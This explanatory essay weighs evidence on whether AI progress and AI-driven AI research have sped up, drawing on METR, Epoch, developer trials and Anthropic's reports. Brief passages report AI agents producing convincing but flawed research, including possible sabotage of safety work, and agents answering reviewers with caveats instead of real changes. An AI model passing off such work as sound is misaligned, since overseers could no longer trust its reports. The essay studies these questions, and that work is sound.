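Some observers expected a slowdown by now. The online essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimated that the horizon had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from roughly threefold before. It attributed much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for this can increase that share tenfold only twice before it reaches the whole budget. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the budget does. The essay therefore predicted that seven-month doublings would return in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which shows no sign of that slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

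### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on an ordinary benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, approach a ceiling as models improve. Lee's example is MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% three years later. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score near 93%. Progress on such a test always seems to slow eventually, however fast the models are improving.

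The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining more than three dozen benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model. The index uses the same idea that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on a(θ − b). Models scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks can then share a scale, and new, harder benchmarks can extend it upwards. On this scale, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

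Epoch noticed that the best score on its capabilities index may have begun rising faster around April 2024. It later estimated that the score had risen roughly 15 points a year since then, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier, which is a gain of about 16 points a year. Like the time horizon, the index's rise sped up once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since.

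News coverage can easily give a different impression because new records now come much more often than in GPT-4's time, though each is a smaller step. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

The most careful attempt to tell these shapes apart is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. To each measure the researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the score and t the time in years:

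| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant, but different for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one bend | May change once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
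| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Doubles at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A reasoning model is one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was among the first.

Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so the names of the curves can mislead. The straight line in the table represents exponential growth in the horizon itself, the "exponential" curve represents much faster growth, and the hyperbola is more extreme still. A simple hyperbola in the horizon itself, the closest match to von Foerster's curve, would have the logarithm a − ln(t₀ − t), which is not among the eight curves.

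A flexible curve can always closely match the data it was fitted to, so Epoch tested the curves on later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, measured its errors in predicting scores over the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over six months. They also checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve ranked first, and prepared the data in four ways. One of these draws a line between successive record scores, so that a company that releases models more often does not seem to be progressing faster.

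The index, the time horizon and the mathematics score all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted the data best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted the data best. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not trained for. However, there was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

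The result favours a step to a faster but constant pace over a pace that keeps rising, though not conclusively. Several of the curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch could not determine a growth rate precisely. The researchers also knew about reasoning models when they chose the curves, which gave the split some advantage. The cause of the 2024 break is a bigger problem for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, because a new training method explains it well enough without AI systems helping to build their successors.

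### Whether another step came in 2026

Epoch's study appeared just as Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at hacking that came two months after Opus 4.6. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the new model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index. Outside estimates put it on trend on the public index, but a commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that these were converted from Anthropic's own figures, so they were less independent than they seemed.

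Todd weighed four explanations. First, the result might be a fluke, or might reflect a company catching up after lagging behind on the public index. Second, Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run that it could not soon repeat, which would fit the model's price, about five times higher. Third, the model might have learned general skills in planning and correcting errors, in which case the acceleration should continue. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. He found the first two most plausible.

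He also proposed a test: if Mythos really was ahead of trend, its 80% horizon should be about six hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four. That falls short, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 was only about one hour, so it had still doubled twice in roughly two months.

TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the results from public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks unreleased models rule out this explanation, and relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the pace had very roughly doubled on Anthropic's version of the index.

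A less familiar measurement also points to acceleration. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its researchers had made a median forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra probably managed between 15 and 40 minutes in 2026. Longer written reasoning cannot account for the gain, since the test excludes it. But Astra came close to saturating this set of tasks too, and the full range of the estimate is 8 minutes to an hour.

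There was one clear step in 2024 and possibly another in 2026. A series of steps could still amount to a hyperbola if each raised the pace and the intervals between them shrank. But two steps give only one interval, so it is too early to tell whether the intervals are shrinking.

### What the units can and cannot show

Between GPT-5 and Astra, the Epoch index rose by 11% and METR's horizon grew about thirteenfold, though both are measures of the same progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a rise of 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months.

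Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent equal amounts of improvement, the way degrees Celsius represent equal differences in temperature. If so, whether progress is exponential depends on the units, as it did in Thorstad's comparison of intelligence with hardware. The argument is right about ability in general, but it is less of a problem for hours of human work, which mean something outside the test. Changing the units also does not easily remove a true infinity. For example, the logarithm of a hyperbola still becomes infinite on the same date.

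A system would not need infinite intelligence to have an infinite time horizon. Suppose it has a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour of work. Its 50% horizon is about 34 hours. If the chance falls to 1%, the horizon is 69 hours, and if the system learns to catch every mistake, the horizon is infinite, even though it may be no more intelligent at any single step. This is roughly why many people expect METR's curve to bend upwards eventually. A commenter on Todd's essay doubted that it would, because a junior programmer who masters tasks lasting several weeks is not necessarily ready to run a project lasting several years.

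Todd's favourite measure is revenue, because customers pay for it and companies can hardly game it. By his count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The apparent shortening of the doubling time could come entirely from adding together companies that grow at different constant rates, since OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The growth rate keeps rising until the faster company makes up nearly all of the total, then levels off at tenfold.

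### Tasks that a computer can score

The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on these fields, partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, claiming that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, they seldom require the model to conserve resources, and they rarely penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar for work that has to be reliable.

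These are good reasons not to believe that AI can do a week of anybody's job, but they are weaker objections to the trend. If real tasks were always ten times as hard as METR's, the curve would be a little over three doublings lower, but the doubling time would be the same. Marcus himself notes that the 80% chart has the same general shape. These objections would undo the evidence of a speed-up only if the gap between the test and real work were widening.

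For November's update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Neither task has earlier results for comparison, so they show a weakness but not whether it is shrinking. Naam, however, compares the benchmark with real research work over several months. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas forecasters infer many hours from the index. He says OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

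## Experiments and company records on AI doing AI research

Benchmarks measure what AI models can do, but an intelligence explosion depends on how much those models speed up the development of the next ones. AI can contribute to that work to different degrees. Mostly it assists researchers, who pick the question, have AI write code or run an analysis, and decide what the result means. In AI-led research, people set the goal and supervise while AI plans and carries out the steps. In a closed loop, AI would choose the projects, do the work and train its own successor without needing people. Readers can easily mistake good evidence of assistance for evidence that the loop is closing.

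### Programmers with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure how much AI helps is to randomly decide whether someone may use it for a task. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who maintain software that anyone may inspect and reuse. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how the developers picked jobs from their own to-do lists, broke them into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of the 246 tasks, and the developers recorded their screens as they worked.

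AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts a 38% reduction.

The slowdown itself is of limited use today. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so AI probably could add little to their knowledge of the code, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. The confidence interval is also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The finding about self-reports is more useful now, because people who had just finished a task were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down, and much of the later evidence consists of people estimating their own gains.

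METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

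METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Of the developers who stayed, between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

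A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the last task out of the trial, METR measures no gain.

The timings were also less reliable because some developers ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025, and is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks. Such experiments will get harder to run as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

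Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on unreliable self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant thought AI had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would not have bothered to do by hand. Looking back, participants also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial at that time. The trial involved different people and tasks, so both results could be right, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the survey somewhat.

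### Giving agents a whole research question

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

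They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about describing and controlling the characters a language model adopts. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credit for chips, and full access to a computer and the internet.

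The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments on rented chips. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable prose. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of them, David Africa, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

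According to the logs, the agents' initial ideas were much like the human authors', but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. They could also consult AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

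Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own answers to compare with. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", both worked on the study, and its result fits a view they already held. They guarded against this reasonably well by releasing the reviews and asking twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median collaborator thought success was possible, giving the agents a 30% chance of an acceptable paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

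Blind review seems to be a fairer test. In 2025, an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the bar for acceptance. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can generate papers cheaply, submit many and publicize only the successes. Acceptance is also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

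Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. The Prime Intellect team reported that agents running a large automated search beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT contest, where METR's six models had made only small contributions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a similar success in safety research, in which agents invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving their general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

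The comparison favours the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and had to propose a method in a single attempt. The result is still impressive, since the problems are real and the methods carried over to new settings. But someone had already turned each problem into a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research also includes vaguer tasks that are hard to check, where agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no AI tried to sabotage the research.

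How much these weaknesses slow AI companies down depends on how much of their progress comes from open-ended research rather than from raising scores on known measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much comes from each. If most of it comes from raising scores, agents with poor research judgment could still speed up AI development a great deal.

### What the companies report about themselves

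AI companies have records that outside experimenters can't match. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware also reports a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview raised it about 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware adds that all these figures are unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

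Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that it implies a large gain. He finds that if each line is as good and as concise as before, AI coding agents more than double a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

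A simple example shows how sensitive such an inference is. Let research output be

$$R = C^{s}\,O^{1-s}$$

where C is code, O is everything else a researcher does and s is the weight of coding. If O stays the same and C rises eightfold, R doubles when s is a third and rises 2.8-fold when s is a half. But if only half of the new total is useful code, C has really risen fourfold, and with s at a third the gain is just 1.6-fold.

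Anthropic has also used staff surveys, including the one in which engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if this were literally true, the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. METR also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which had a small sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at the time, but for reasons Anthropic had not given.

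In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. According to thezvi, Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise is remarkable even if the models overrated Claude's role. But the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and the tasks that people hand over last may matter most.

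OpenAI has made comparable claims with less detail. In July it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page document on GPT-5.6's abilities and safety does not mention this. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

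### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an outside organization that saw Anthropic's internal records and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined Anthropic's computing power, headcount, measures of training efficiency, and benchmark scores of unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models themselves.

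METR at first expected no marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and depends on computing power, so a large speed-up seemed to require a large increase in something else. By the end, most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the earlier rate, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

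| What METR or Anthropic estimated | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
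| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. A different assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are can move the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

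METR offers two explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the opposite suspicion about an earlier model, that Anthropic might inflate its scores by optimizing for its own set of benchmarks. The 1.4 deserves more attention than it got in the headlines about doubled speed, though every version of the estimate is above 1.

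METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up is due to AI, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher said AI let staff test far more ideas, because programming one used to take a day or two and some had not seemed worth the time. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

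In informal Slack polls, the company's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them with little thought. METR's 2025 trial supports that caution.

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI assisting researchers. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But they reported "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions might come soon. This is consistent with Anthropic's 26% figure only if much of the work Claude leads is outside those parts.

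Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it to cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. Someone worried about the speed of AI progress could reasonably withhold such details for that reason, but a company would also want to keep them from its competitors.

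METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. METR reported that Anthropic refused a few requests for data and halfway through dropped a planned check on how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

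*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* on uncutnews.ch, which translates METR's summary into German, gives reasons the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. It may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. Naam's figures for real research tasks at OpenAI grew more slowly than the benchmarks, which makes an overestimate seem more likely for research work in general.

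### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 stated that AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but had not yet doubled its speed. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that better models no longer scored visibly higher.

The private version, which METR also saw, was closer to the threshold. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though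 it agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

METR compared the present pace of research with the past, while Anthropic compares it with a world without AI, so a doubling by METR's measure does not by itself show whether AI has doubled the speed of research. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's added help the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. The true factor is somewhat higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

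Sceptics point out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in what could be the largest offering ever, and that shares are easier to sell when a company's product improves itself. This is a good reason to distrust the unaudited productivity figures. It explains the August report less well, because the public statement was more modest than the private one, and METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. Reporting a higher figure can also hurt the company, which may then have to take more safety measures, and it gives politicians a reason to intervene.

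### Why a faster pace is not yet a loop

A company that doubles its pace once makes twice as much progress each year as it did before, but its progress does not keep accelerating. Runaway self-improvement requires each gain to speed up research by more than its growing difficulty slows it down.

Suppose AI has raised a company's progress from one unit a year to two. If its help stays at that level, the company's total progress is two units after one year, four after two and six after three. If each unit instead adds 10% to the pace, after allowing for harder problems, the totals are 2.2, 5.0 and 8.9, and the total becomes infinite after about five and a quarter years. After one year, the two cases differ by about 10%, far less than METR's uncertainty about the present pace.

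The Slack polls can be used to illustrate how a large gain could fail to produce a loop. Suppose they were accurate, AI made people 12 times as fast at part of the work, and the company's pace doubled as a result. If the rest of the work still went at the old speed, the part that AI sped up would have taken about 55% of the time before. Even if AI did that part instantly, the pace would rise only from 2 to 2.2 times the original. To go much further, AI would have to take over some of the other 45%. That includes judging which experiments are worth running, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly, and waiting for training runs to finish, which better programming does little to shorten.

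METR did not find a bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress within the next 12 months. This finding deserves some weight because METR's staff saw data on algorithms, chips and experiments that nobody else outside the company has seen. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they said they were not confident in it. There is also some evidence of the feedback that a loop needs. The self-reported gains in the Slack polls had doubled in a few months, and METR thought AI was responsible for a growing share of the acceleration.

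Progress can keep accelerating, at least for a while, with people still doing part of the work, if each new model makes them more productive than the last. Even if AI did all the work, progress would not run away if returns to research diminished fast enough. Measuring AI's share of the work is therefore no substitute for measuring the pace of progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and then held steady, METR would find it at about twice the old rate in late 2027. With the 10% feedback in the example, it would be at about 2.5 times the old rate by then and 3.2 times in late 2028. Telling the two cases apart would probably take both measurements, because the present estimate is so uncertain.

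## What expert forecasts and financial markets expect

In early November Anthropic said it planned to publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat. Another estimate of the current pace would probably not show whether the acceleration will continue. Expert forecasts and investors' decisions offer other evidence about whether AI progress will run away. Experts can say directly how sudden they expect the change to be. Investors reveal their expectations less directly, because the interest they demand on a thirty-year loan depends on how rich they expect to be in thirty years.

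### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 it asked some of them how likely the intelligence-explosion argument was to be broadly correct. According to this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of those who answered, 12% said quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The median answer in 2022 was again "about even".

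The researchers also estimated how soon such a speed-up would follow human-level AI, which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median answer was a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty.

Only about a fifth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2016 replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The respondents in both years had never seen an AI agent run hundreds of experiments by itself. Their answers are a good record of how open the field considered the question before then, but they are little help in judging the evidence of 2026.

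### How the wording moves the date

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) lists the dates forecast in earlier surveys of researchers. The median date for human-level AI was 2061 among 352 researchers in the first survey and about 2059 among 738 in 2022. When AI Impacts asked again in 2023, the median among 2,778 respondents was 2047.

In the same 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation*, rather than every *task*, better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. The researchers' answers are therefore very unlikely to reflect one consistent view of the future, and the size of the gap makes a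 ten-year shift between surveys seem less significant.

Later forecasts differ at least as much in what they ask about:

| Who forecast, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes several tests but needs no robot | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "general" AI system, which must also handle a robot | October 2032 |
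| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. Its harder question requires a single system to pass an adversarial Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge, and have general robotic ability, including assembling a complicated model car. A delay in robotics could push the forecast date back by years without slowing AI research.

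The last two rows come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Superforecasters are people who have predicted unusually well in the past. The dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without that condition would be later than 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The panel also answered half a year before METR reported on Anthropic.

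Economists have been more cautious than AI researchers. In a survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, though the answers again depended on how the question was asked. When the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists in 2023 how AI would affect world growth over the next decade, 64% chose a rise to between 4% and 6% a year, though many added that they expected less.

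These dates don't indicate how sudden the change will be. Two people can both expect AGI in 2032 while one expects superintelligence by the end of that year and the other expects firms to take thirty years to learn to use AGI. Only questions about what follows human-level AI, such as AI Impacts' pair covering the next two and thirty years, can distinguish these views, and forecasters ask them far less often than they ask for a date.

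### The revisions of November 2026

After METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, several well-known forecasters said they now expected an intelligence explosion sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was the lead author of "AI 2027", as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". A year earlier, with progress running behind the scenario, he had given up the 2027 date and put AGI at around 2030.

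Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. He had earlier argued that takeoff would be slow and visible in the economy. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. By "naively" she means that the extrapolation ignores whatever might get in the way, so it is not her forecast. It is still far from her 2020 model, which gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI and a 10% chance before 2030. By 2022 she had moved the median to 2040.

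Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to speed up this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi, while METR's best estimate was 2. His forecast now looks too low, although the top of his range reaches the bottom of METR's. Greenblatt also estimated that Mythos had raised labour productivity by a factor of about 1.6, Todd reported, while Anthropic's staff claimed a factor of four.

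Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, changed his AGI forecast on 25 November. He had long given even odds of AGI by 2028, and VentureBeat calls him one of the field's most famously steady forecasters, with a timeline almost two decades old. He could bring the 2028 date forward by two years at most, so the change is small, but it is notable because he had kept the same forecast since before ChatGPT.

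Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year. But these revisions should not count as separate pieces of evidence, because most of them followed one heavily redacted report and the people involved know one another well. Mother Jones mentions, for example, that Cotra and Christiano are married. According to the magazine, most people even in this small community think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. A sceptic it quotes said that the METR report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence.

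thezvi made only a minor revision, because he thought the acceleration had been obvious for some time. That is a fair warning against measuring news by how many people change their minds. Someone who had already taken AI companies at their word learned little in November, while someone who had assumed that they were exaggerating learned a good deal.

### People who expect slower progress

Naam published the most detailed case for slower progress the same month, comparing the benchmarks with real research work at OpenAI and Google. He points out that if the forecasts he criticizes are right, AI should be doing tasks next year that take people years. He used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic had not released any in comparable detail. METR's report is about Anthropic and well-specified tasks. Naam and METR could both be right if AI is improving very fast on work with clear instructions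 and much more slowly on messy work, or if Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI and Google.

Marcus argued in May that much of the recent advance probably came from adding tools to language models, such as programs that run code and check results, rather than from making the models larger. He concluded that spending another trillion dollars on larger models would not necessarily continue the trend. This would be a strong objection to a forecast that assumes progress comes only from larger models, but it is a weaker objection to the November forecasts, because an AI that helps improve AI can also improve the tools. Marcus remained unconvinced by later models, and in September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

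Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", a phrase quoted in a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. He has argued that many recent gains came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Companies pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model, so it cannot keep growing faster than their computing budgets.

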